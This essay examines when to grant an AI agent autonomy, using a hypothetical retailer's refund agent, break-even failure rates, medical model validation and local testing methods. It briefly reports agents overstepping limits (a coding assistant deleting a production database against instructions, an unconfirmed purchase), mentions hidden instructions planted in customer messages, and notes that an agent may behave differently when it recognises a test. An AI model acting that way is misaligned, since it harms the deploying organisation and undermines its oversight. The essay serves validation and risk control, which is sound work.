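# Granting AI systems autonomy on evidence from the deploying organisation's own setting

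## The decision to delegate and the failure rate it can tolerate

An AI agent is software built around one or more AI models. It produces text and also takes actions, such as looking up records, sending messages and moving money. Organisations often begin by having a person approve each of an agent's actions. Approval takes staff time, and eventually someone proposes dropping it for part of the work. This would expand the agent's authority, meaning what it may do without a person approving each action. One basis for such a proposal is local validation, which means testing the system on the organisation's own cases, tools, data and rules.

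A hypothetical online retailer receives 2,000 requests a week for refunds of $200 or less. An agent reads each request, looks up the order and the refund policy, and proposes to pay or refuse. An employee checks every proposal, at a cost of $3 a case, before the agent carries it out. A wrong decision costs the retailer $150 on average, because the retailer either pays an invalid claim or refuses a valid one and loses the customer. The retailer is considering letting the agent decide these refunds alone. Requests above $200 would still go to a person.

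### Ability and authority

There is no agreed test for what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI's covers systems that accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's requires that a language model direct its own process and use of tools. A program that followed a fixed script for every refund, and used a language model only to read the customer's message, would fit OpenAI's wording better than Anthropic's. For the retailer, the label matters much less than the fact that the program's output, a payment or a refusal, takes effect unless somebody stops it.

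*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as the transfer of authority and responsibility, within stated boundaries, along with the task. The delegator therefore has to settle who answers for the outcome. The retailer has given its agent the task of drafting decisions but not yet the authority to make them.

An organisation deciding how much autonomy to give an AI system has to consider more than the system's skill. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, compare this to employment, where a person may be fully able to do a job and still need sign-off first. Their framework, which comes out of ExxonMobil's internal reviews of AI projects, grades capability and permission on separate scales, and capability sets only an upper bound on permission. Two of the company's systems have less permission than their capability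 would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could run a whole repair from a single instruction, but engineers supervise it and approve the consequential steps because an unsupervised repair can corrupt data that other systems depend on. The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks but only advises, partly because nobody can undo the installation of wrongly sized equipment down a well. By the same reasoning, a weaker system may have more freedom than a stronger one if its scope is narrow enough.

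Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, also treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, and they grade it by the role left to the person. At level 1 the person is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the person and the agent are collaborators, who divide the tasks. At level 3 the person is a consultant, whom the agent asks for preferences and expertise as it plans and acts. At level 4 the person is an approver, who steps in only when the agent is stuck or an action is consequential enough to need approval. At level 5 the person is an observer, who can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch.

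Zheng and colleagues define an "allowed autonomy level", from A1 to A5, that reflects how much accountability the organisation is willing to assume. An A1 agent performs single tasks when a person calls it. An A2 agent advises, and people decide and act. An A3 agent acts under supervision, and any action that nobody approves beforehand must be reversible or have a way to limit the damage. At A4, people set the goal and constraints but no longer approve individual actions, some of which may be irreversible. At A5, people set only policy.

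Today the retailer's employees are approvers, and the agent works at A3. The proposal is harder to place because an employee who no longer sees the small refunds is close to an observer of them, but is still an approver of the refund work as a whole, since larger sums still need approval. On the ExxonMobil scale, the small refunds would move to A4, or stay at A3 if the retailer can reliably recover mistaken payments. A level is therefore a rough label, and a usable permission also needs a defined scope of authority, meaning the kinds of action, limits and conditions to which it applies.

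Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay at A3 or below, and they ask for significantly stronger justification above A3. Their procedure depends on whether the risk is acceptable, which they judge with their company's existing risk questionnaires. An organisation that wants to test its agent needs a standard it can compare with the test results.

### Two sources of chance

The obvious test is to run the agent on the retailer's own refund requests and count the failures. A failure is an action or output that a competent human adjudicator, given the facts, would judge unacceptable under the organisation's written criteria. Examples are refusing a valid claim and refunding an item that was never returned when the policy requires a return. The count is subject to chance because both the agent and the person or system judging it can be inconsistent.

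An agent may approve a request on one run and refuse the identical request on the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks, one of which, τ-bench, simulates customer service, including refunds. They set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in a model's output, to zero wherever the model allowed it. Outcomes still varied because of factors such as rounding in the arithmetic and changes in server load. Their consistency score for a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 when it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 when it succeeds four times in five. Averaged over tasks, the scores were low to modest for every model, and two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability overall.

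Newer models show the same spread. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports twenty runs on each of 507 business-workflow tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.31% of single attempts, but its estimated chance of succeeding on all twenty runs, averaged over the tasks, was 46.89%. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of succeeding on all twenty runs was only 17.60%. The older GPT-5.2 succeeded on every run for 44 tasks, failed on every run for 77, and had mixed results on the other 386. One run on each of many refund requests can still give a fair estimate of the average failure rate, but a single success doesn't show that a particular kind of request is safe to delegate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated tests, with more runs where results vary or mistakes are more serious.

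Some of the variation comes from the instructions. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) found that the reliability of agents that operate ordinary computer programs depends on how people specify the task as well as on how the agent's behaviour varies. If a refund policy allows returns "within a reasonable time", an agent may interpret it differently from one day to the next. The retailer can remove that source of variation by specifying a number of days.

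The evaluator is the person, program or AI model that decides whether an action was a failure. An AI judge, which is a language model, may give different verdicts on the same refund in different runs. Rabanser and colleagues used such a judge to look for rule violations and list it among the limitations of their study. People disagree as well. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) sorts disagreements between two human annotators into plain error, ambiguous evidence, unclear labelling rules and contradictions within the source document. Even a fixed answer key can be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, and measured accuracy rose significantly on the remaining tasks.

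The agent may act differently on the same request, and the evaluator may judge the same action differently. A measured failure rate of 1% may therefore come from an agent that fails on 1% of requests, or from a worse agent and an evaluator that misses some of its failures. The retailer must judge whether, despite this variation, evidence from its own setting can justify letting the agent decide refunds of up to $200 alone.

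### The break-even failure rate

Any answer needs a tolerable failure rate, the highest share of failures at which the organisation would still grant the authority. The retailer can derive one from its costs. Let q be the agent's failure rate, L the average loss from a failure, c the cost of reviewing one case and h the failure rate that remains after human review. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss per case is qL. If a person reviews the case, the retailer pays c and still expects to lose hL. Delegation is cheaper when

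qL < c + hL,

and dividing by L gives

q < h + c/L.

Lonkar proves the same condition for choosing between accepting a machine's reading of a financial document and sending it to a reviewer. If reviewers make no errors (h = 0), a review costs c = $3 and an accepted error loses L = $150, the highest tolerable failure rate is 3/150, or 2%.

| Agent's failure rate | Failures a week | Weekly loss without review | Weekly cost of reviewing every case |
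|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | $1,500 | $6,000 |
| 1% | 20 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| 2% | 40 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| 3% | 60 | $9,000 | $6,000 |

Manufacturers were familiar with this comparison long before AI. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes the statistician W. Edwards Deming's "all-or-none rule", under which a manufacturer inspects every incoming part if the share of defects exceeds the cost of inspection divided by the cost of a defect found later, and otherwise inspects none. In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid 30 cents to test each circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so the break-even defect rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were defective, but the company tested them all and wasted $17.76 on every 60-circuit set. In another, a department store paid 25 cents to check a transaction and $500 to correct an error later. Its break-even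 rate was 0.05% and its error rate was 0.1%, so checking every transaction was cheaper.

Deming's rule assumes that a defective part always makes the finished product fail a test, so every defect is found and its cost is known. But when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may complain or may never come back, and the retailer has to estimate what that costs. The rule also assumes a stable defect rate, which is why even a firm that normally inspects nothing still samples some deliveries.

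The limit varies from case to case because L does. At $3 a review, the break-even rate is 15% for an error that costs $20 and 0.3% for one that costs $1,000. The economic reason for a ceiling such as $200 is that it restricts the agent to cases with roughly similar losses, so one limit can apply to all of them. The limit's dependence on L also explains why an agent can be useful as an assistant but unfit to work alone. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. At the retailer's review cost, and with perfect reviewers, such an agent should act alone only where a failure costs less than $30.

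The least certain term is h. Setting it to zero assumes that employees catch every failure, which they do not. Feng and colleagues warn that a disengaged approver drifts into rubber-stamping. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes measuring this by slipping known-bad outputs into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the retailer's reviewers caught a fixed 80% of the agent's failures and introduced none of their own, the limit would rise from 2% to 2.5%, because each $3 review would prevent fewer failures.

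Assumptions about reviewers can greatly change the result. When *READY or Not* (2026) lowered the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% and left the agents' test results unchanged, the average share of cases that needed review rose by 23 percentage points, and 311 of 496 deployment policies sent every case to a person. A high h also has a perverse effect in the formula, because careless checking by people makes a careless agent look acceptable. Until the retailer has measured its reviewers, it should use h = 0, which gives the strictest limit its other figures allow.

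The retailer then halves the 2% break-even rate and sets its limit at 1%. It would gain nothing from delegating at the break-even rate, and its estimate of L is uncertain. If a wrong decision cost $300, the break-even rate would be 1%. The formula also omits some costs of delegation, above all monitoring, which Tomašev and colleagues count among the overheads that can make delegating to a human cheaper. At 30 cents a case, monitoring alone would lower the break-even rate to 1.8%. The factor of two is a judgement, and a retailer with better cost data could defend a smaller one. The margin doesn't allow for luck in the test, which depends on how many cases the retailer tries.

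The organisation has to set the failure rate it can tolerate before testing. Someone who has already seen a result of 1.3% will find reasons to justify a limit of 1.5%. Lonkar requires that organisations set acceptance limits before they examine results and not relax them afterwards, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* calls for setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin.

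### Losses that an average conceals

The formula uses the average loss per failure, which can be estimated reliably from records when failures cost similar amounts or when the rare expensive ones happen often enough to be counted. Suppose that one failure in 5,000 exposes other customers' payment details and costs the retailer $500,000. The true average loss is then about $250 and the break-even rate is 1.2%. But at a 1% failure rate the agent fails 20 times a week, so a failure this expensive happens about once in 250 weeks. A year of records would most likely not include one, and the retailer would keep using $150 as the average loss. If one failure in 500 exposed payment details, the average loss would be about $1,150 and the break-even rate 0.26%, and three months of records might still easily not include such a failure.

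Knowing the true average would not remove the difficulty. Savings of $3,000 a week cover ordinary refund errors as they occur, but they cannot cover a loss that closes the business or help a customer whose data has already leaked. AI agents have already caused such failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

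A single overall score can also hide severe failures. Lonkar proves that for any weighted average of quality scores, a system can beat a rival overall while doing worse on the dimension that matters most. If that dimension carries a tenth of the weight, a system that scores zero on it and is perfect elsewhere averages 0.9, ahead of a rival that scores 0.8 on everything. Lonkar proposes setting a separate maximum rate for each critical kind of error and keeping a system under human review if it exceeds any of them, whatever its overall score. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score and treat them as hard constraints, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

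A separate limit helps only where a test could show that the agent meets it. The break-even rate for the $500,000 exposure is 3/500,000, or six in a million. To show with any confidence that the agent meets that rate, the retailer would need around half a million cases without one such failure, which is nearly five years of requests. It is sounder to keep this kind of action outside the grant and, where possible, to remove the agent's ability to take it. For example, an agent that can open only the record of the customer it is serving cannot expose other customers' records.

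Published escalation rules take a similar approach. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent must hand a case to a person if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. An irreversible action therefore goes to a person however confident the agent is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and reserves human review for those that are high-impact, irreversible, external or novel. Refunds don't fit neatly into either group. A refund is external, and reversible only if the customer cooperates, but at $200 any one mistake is a small loss that the retailer can absorb.

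A $200 ceiling limits each refund but not their total, so a false story that works on the agent once may work 2,500 times in a weekend and cost the retailer half a million dollars. The 1% figure is valid only if errors occur more or less independently. The retailer also needs to guard against linked errors by capping the total the agent can pay out before a person reviews the refunds.

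## Evidence from the organisation's own setting compared with general evidence

The retailer has set its limit at 1% and needs to estimate the agent's failure rate. It could test the agent on its own refund requests. It could also use general evidence, meaning results from elsewhere, such as the agent's score on a benchmark (a published set of test tasks) or its record at another company. General evidence is cheap because someone else has already paid to collect it.

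An agent's failure rate depends on the cases it handles as much as on the agent itself. Suppose an agent fails on 0.2% of simple requests and on 4% of those where the customer and the warehouse disagree about an item's condition. At a bookshop where such disputes make up 5% of requests, the agent would fail on about 0.4% of all cases. At a clothing retailer where they make up 30%, it would fail on about 1.3%. If the clothing retailer granted the agent autonomy based on the bookshop's record, it would exceed its 1% limit even if that record were accurate.

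The two shops may also give the agent different tools, data and return policies. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of 94 tasks from companies that use agents in their core business, suggests how much the tools matter. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in one agent program, Claude Code, and 53.45 in another, Codex. Scores also ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources. Colleagues and procedures matter too. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks mostly test technical tasks in isolation, while much valuable work depends on relations within an organisation. A refund agent may have the full policy and still fail because it hasn't been told that the warehouse records returns two days late.

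### The medical debate

Medicine has the longest experience with this problem. Hospitals use prediction models to estimate the chance that a patient has or will develop a condition. Developers usually test a model first on the population that supplied its training data (internal validation), then on patients from another place or a later period (external validation). Both tests commonly use the AUROC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

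Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that even many successful external validations cannot guarantee that a model will work at the next hospital.

- Patients differ between hospitals. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% elsewhere. Every model in the study separated malignant from benign tumours better at the cancer centres.
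- Measurements differ. One model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients who were alike in personal characteristics and in hospital factors such as the scanner, it fell to 0.52. Much of the model's apparent skill may have come from the hospital's routines, which another hospital need not share.
- Patients and treatment change over time. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, overestimated mortality in Britain and Ireland by a growing margin. Between 2001 and 2011 actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the model's average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%.

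EuroSCORE continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, even as its risk estimates grew worse. Van Calster and colleagues often find that when the place or time changes, rankings tend to stay accurate more than estimated risks do. This matters for delegation because the retailer's limit applies to a failure rate. Evidence that one agent is better than another doesn't show that either fails on fewer than 1% of the retailer's requests.

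Van Calster and colleagues recommend studies at many sites, followed by a local validation before a hospital adopts a model. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, would drop external validation as the deciding test. Researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, and the patients in them may not resemble those of the hospital that buys the model. Many models also use operational inputs, which reflect how a hospital delivers care. Youssef and colleagues say that if a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, that would need explaining. A prediction's usefulness also depends on what staff do with it, which varies between teams.

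One proposal is for each hospital to test a model on its own historical records, run it silently on current patients, and repeat the validation after deployment because conditions change. Companies that run machine-learning systems already do this routinely. The proposal is argued rather than tested in a trial, so it doesn't show that hospitals that validate locally get better outcomes. *Adaptive validation strategies for real-world clinical artificial intelligence* (2025) starts from the related problem that technical measures often fail to predict a tool's clinical impact, and proposes a range of study designs for different kinds of tool.

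### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example in this debate of a model that failed to transfer to new settings is a sepsis warning model that Epic Systems, a supplier of health-record software, released in 2018. Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, for which Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert setting they studied, the model missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases. It raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the gap between these results and Epic's to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had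 identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

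A local test can show that a software vendor and the deploying organisation define success differently. The vendor might count a refund decision as correct if the customer doesn't complain, so paying an invalid claim would count as correct.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the published tests of Epic's original sepsis model and found an average AUROC of 0.65. In one of the studies, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Epic's own results were more accurate for its model of patient deterioration, which averaged 0.79 in the published tests compared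 with Epic's 0.80. But that model ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in one network, so even an accurate average from a vendor can mislead an individual hospital.

Epic released a second sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the model over 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems that had each made this adjustment.

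| Health system | AUROC | Alert setting that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new model beat the old one at every site, which is good general evidence for preferring it, but that result doesn't show where a hospital should set the alert. Had Michigan copied Emory's setting of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The figures in the last column depend on the speed of the hospital's laboratory as well as on the software, because without a blood count the model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to validate the model locally before relying on it, and note that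 health systems commonly adopt such tools without doing so. Because all four sites had adjusted the model, the study cannot show how much the adjustment helped.

### From benchmarks to workplaces

Most of the comparable evidence on AI agents comes from programming, where benchmarks are plentiful and much of the work is public. One benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, uses real problems from open-source projects and counts a code change as correct if it passes automated tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, to review 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR adjusted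 the AI results for the reviewers' inconsistency. After that adjustment, the acceptance rate for AI changes was still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Their reasons included poor style, breaking other code and failing to fix the problem.

Both measurements used the same tasks, so the gap came from replacing an automated test with the judgement of the people who would have to maintain the code. METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, that the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that better instructions might have removed many of the faults. Benchmarks can also be too harsh. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests in open-source projects often check for one particular solution and may reject others that work. Epoch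 AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) tested whether a higher benchmark score leads to more finished work. On June 12, 2026, a US export-control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared 297 of these developers before, during and after the suspension with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The outcome was the share of proposed code changes that developers merged into the project within seven days. The estimated effect of access to Fable 5 on this share was +1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across five other model upgrades, involving 1,208 developers, the share changed by −0.9 points (−1.9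 to +0.2).

Hua suspects that developers mostly hand over tasks the older model could already do. If that is right, an agent's higher score on hard problems is weak evidence of how it will handle routine refunds. But the study had little room to detect an improvement. Developers had merged more than 90% of their changes within a week even before Fable 5 came out, and in a sample of 2,019 changes, 95% were merged by the developers who wrote them, usually without anyone else's approval. The intervals are also wide by the retailer's standards. The retailer tolerates a failure rate of only 1%, and a difference of one percentage point would not be detectable within the first interval.

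Even the ranking of models can change between general benchmarks and workplace tasks. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) compared a widely used index of many benchmarks with results on routine office tasks, such as processing spreadsheets and querying databases. Llama 3.1 70B ranked near the bottom of the index but near the top on the office tasks. The models are older, but the comparison weakens the case for choosing an agent by its general score alone.

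Some companies have responded by building tests from their own work. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta turned its developers' requests to a coding agent into 132 tasks with automated tests. Public benchmarks consist largely of bug fixes in Python, but most of Meta's tasks were in Hack, a language used at Meta, and refactoring (reorganising existing code) and new features were more common than bug fixes. Five leading models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of Meta's tasks. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, built a test set from its own engineers' sessions. The median task description in it had 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). People leave out much of the detail when they write requests at work, so an agent that does well with full instructions may do worse with theirs.

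A test from one workplace may not suit another. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) studied 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used an agent. They compared the longer sessions with three public collections and found marked differences in length, in the types of task and in how users moved between them. They conclude that no single pattern of use is realistic for everyone. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), which contains 852 tasks from one company's work, similarly warns that its results may not represent other organisations.

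### Objections to relying on local evidence alone

Local samples are often small. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that validating a prediction model takes at least 100 to 200 cases of the less common outcome. At a failure rate of 1%, the retailer would need 10,000 requests, or five weeks, to collect 100 failures. Checking a failure rate against a limit can take fewer cases than validating a model that estimates each patient's risk, but a shop with 20 requests a week would still need almost two years to see as many as the retailer sees in one week. The shop also has less need to collect this evidence, because having a person review every request, at $3 each, costs it only $60 a week. Organisations with few cases and expensive reviews, as in legal work, can't keep a person in charge so cheaply and have to rely more on evidence from elsewhere.

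A large sample can still be biased. To score tasks automatically, Jha and colleagues kept only requests that tests could check and that had led to an accepted code change. This excluded requests that never led to an accepted change, which may include the hardest ones. The system can also influence the evidence used to judge it. Wong and colleagues warn that sepsis alerts may have prompted clinicians to order the cultures and antibiotics that formed part of the study's definition of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. At the retailer, an employee who sees the agent's proposal before deciding may simply agree with it. These biases are reasons to design a local test carefully, but evidence from another firm can contain them too, and the retailer would find them harder to detect there.

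The people who run the test may also want a particular result. A manager who has promised savings from automation has a reason to leave out awkward cases, or to keep testing until one week's results are good. Van Calster and colleagues similarly warn that when journals require an external validation, researchers may report only the setting where their model did well. Vendors also have a stake in the results. For three of the Epic models that Patel and colleagues reviewed, the company reported higher performance than the independent average. The retailer can at least control its own test by recording every run and having someone who doesn't gain from delegation do the testing. It can also hide from the adjudicators whether a person or the agent made each decision, as METR did with its maintainers.

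Many organisations lack the skills to gather evidence in their own setting. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 75% of the teams in its case studies evaluated their agents without a set of test tasks and expected answers, relying instead on user feedback, monitoring and trials that compared two versions. In its wider survey, only 39% of teams compared their agent with an alternative such as existing software or human work. A firm without experienced software engineers could not easily copy Meta's method, which involved removing each accepted change from the current version of a vast code base and filtering out unreliable tests.

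A refund test is much simpler because the retailer's employees already decide 2,000 cases a week. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes the general point that human review of a working system produces the difficult, realistic test cases that benchmarks lack. The employees' decisions still need checking, since they make mistakes, but the retailer gets them at no extra cost. A local trial can also measure costs that benchmarks leave out. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists supervision, correction, integration and maintenance among them. An agent that meets the 1% limit may still not be worth having if it takes up a full-time engineer.

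### Questions that general evidence answers better

Rare faults are easier to find with data from many users. Suppose a particular combination of currency and discount code makes the agent pay ten times the correct refund, and that this happens once in 100,000 requests. The retailer would see it about once a year. Across 500 retailers of the same size, it would happen about ten times a week. If those retailers reported the fault to a shared vendor, the vendor could warn all of them.

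Comparing sites can also explain why performance varies. Wong and colleagues found that the new sepsis model performed better at hospitals where more cases began before the patient reached a ward, and worse at the two large teaching hospitals, whose patients had more complex illnesses. No single hospital could have seen that pattern in its own data. A hospital that knows about it can check the model's performance separately for patients with complex illnesses. Similarly, if other shops had reported trouble with disputed returns, the clothing retailer could check those separately.

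The retailer also needs outside help with security, because a sample of last month's requests contains few attacks, and none that criminals have yet to invent. Specialists can search deliberately for weaknesses, such as a customer message with hidden instructions that the agent mistakes for orders from the retailer. *Trust, Then Autonomy* (bfilar, 2026), a framework that Sublime Security uses for its own AI products, tells buyers to make vendors prove that a system works in the buyer's environment, and to ask whether people inside and outside the vendor have attacked the system to find its faults. Outside specialists can discover that a trick works on the model, and the retailer then has to check whether an attacker could use it to reach the payment system.

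Most organisations also cannot run tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, because these require rare expertise and secure facilities. The results depend more on the model than on the shop that uses it, so the retailer has no reason to repeat the tests. It can use the published results to decide which tools the agent should have. A model that is skilled at exploiting software flaws should have tighter limits on its access, even if it has handled the retailer's refunds without error.

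General evidence can therefore justify caution more easily than trust. If a serious fault appears at another company, the retailer has reason enough to withhold authority until it has checked its own system for the same fault. A clean record at another company helps the retailer choose which agents to test, and can serve as a starting estimate to combine with its own results, but it does not show how often the agent fails on the retailer's requests.

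## Collecting the evidence before authority is granted

The retailer can measure how often the agent fails on the retailer's own requests before letting it decide any of them alone. The retailer can replay past cases, simulate new ones, run the agent on live cases while employees decide (shadow operation), or let the agent act with a person approving each action. Each method is more realistic than the one before it, but a mistake during the test can also do more harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a similar sequence for software controllers: tests on reserved cases, simulation, shadow operation, and then a limited live release.

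### Replay of past cases

To replay a request, the retailer gives the agent the customer's message and the records as they stood when the message arrived, and judges the proposal against its written criteria. With later records, the agent could read the answer from the order file, for example in a line that says "refund paid". The retailer also has to replace any tool that sends money or messages with a stand-in that only records what the agent tried to do.

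Replay is usually the cheapest method. The retailer can replay a week's 2,000 requests overnight, and the main expense is judging the results. It can also run each case several times to see how much the agent's decisions vary, or test two versions of the agent on the same cases.

The employee's original decision is an imperfect answer key because employees often know things that the agent cannot. For example, one of the retailer's employees may have refused a refund after phoning the warehouse. An agent without that information would either fail the test because it lacked a tool or pass by guessing. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) checked 8,680 factual claims in 2,760 past replies from support staff to questions about a company's referral programme. The documents and customer records available to their agent fully supported only 74.8%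 of the claims, and about half of the unresolved ones concerned missing or incomplete customer records. The company's staff used the unresolved claims to correct documents and give the agent access to more data.

Past records also don't show what would have happened if the decision had been different. When an employee refused a claim, the retailer may never have learned whether it was genuine. *AI as an intervention*, a paper on medical AI, recommends off-policy evaluation, a set of statistical methods that use past data to estimate how a different way of deciding would have turned out. These methods need similar cases in which people decided both ways, so they can't help with a kind of claim that employees have always refused.

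A recording of a past case can't show how the customer would have answered a different question. If the agent asks for a photograph where the employee asked for a receipt, the rest of the recording is useless. According to *READY or Not*, saved runs are enough when a person only accepts or escalates a finished result. If people can intervene partway through, the organisation has to run or simulate the cases again.

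Stoianov and colleagues scored one reply per past conversation and then tested their agents on live customers. In a separate offline comparison, one version's replies matched templates of operators' answers more closely than another's in 74.2% of the contests that had a winner. With live customers, that version closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, while the other closed 84.4%. A replay score can therefore favour the wrong version if it measures something other than what the organisation wants.

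Good results may also come from the agent's memory of the cases. A retailer's private records are unlikely to be in a model's original training data, but the retailer or its vendor may have used them to adjust the agent. The simplest precaution is to replay only requests that arrived after the last adjustment.

### Simulation

In a simulation, the customer can respond to what the agent does. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a food-delivery service whose customer-service agent issues refunds. Each case fixes the customer's situation, the state of the order, the rules in force and the criteria for passing. A language model plays the customer, and a separate program tracks the orders and payments. That program always responds to the same action in the same way, so differences between repeated runs come from the simulated customer or the agent.

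The design guards against two kinds of false success. A refund counts only if the program executed it, whatever the agent told the customer. The simulated customer knows only what a real one would, so it cannot give away the result of a lookup the agent never made. Some cases come in pairs that differ in one fact. In one pair, both customers report that an order has not arrived, but the records show one order as still on its way and the other as delivered. An agent that answers without checking the records will treat both cases alike, even where the rules require different handling.

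The pass rate can still be an incomplete measure of performance. Over five rounds of retraining, the pass rate of Jiang and colleagues' model rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%, but a separate inspection of the simulated conversations found that its bad-case rate fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. GPT-5.4, the model it was meant to replace, passed more of the simulated cases but had a bad-case rate of 4.60%. The retailer should therefore have someone read a sample of the conversations, including those that passed.

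Simulation can also produce situations that are rare in the records, such as a payment system that fails halfway through a refund, and repeat them without risk to customers. Most of the cost is in building the simulation and keeping it up to date. AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* warns that if nobody refreshes a test set, scores stay good while real faults go undetected. Simulated customers also behave only as their designers expect, and an agent may act differently if it recognises a test. Most importantly, the failure rate in a simulation estimates the live rate only if the invented cases resemble live requests in kind and proportion.

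One proposal for choosing which situations to simulate is to derive them from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts, roles and regulations. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (June 2026), Tuan and Sanyal had an AI model write test scenarios under four conditions. In the first, the model received only the agent's role and the industry. In the second, it combined five invented personas with six types of situation. In the third, it received text extracts from the ontology. In the fourth, it received the structured ontology itself, minus 30% of the regulatory constraints, which the researchers held back to make the test less circular.

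The study covered financial technology, insurance and healthcare in the United States, and banking and insurance in Vietnam. The model wrote three sets of 30 scenarios for each combination of condition and setting, which made 1,800 scenarios in total. An AI judge checked how many of 125 legal requirements the scenarios covered. The researchers also put 25 faults into agents' instructions, then ran the scenarios and counted how many of the faults they exposed.

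| Help given to the scenario writer | Legal requirements covered | Faults exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Role and industry only | 41% | 48% |
| Personas and situations | 33% | 53% |
| Extracts from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| Structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

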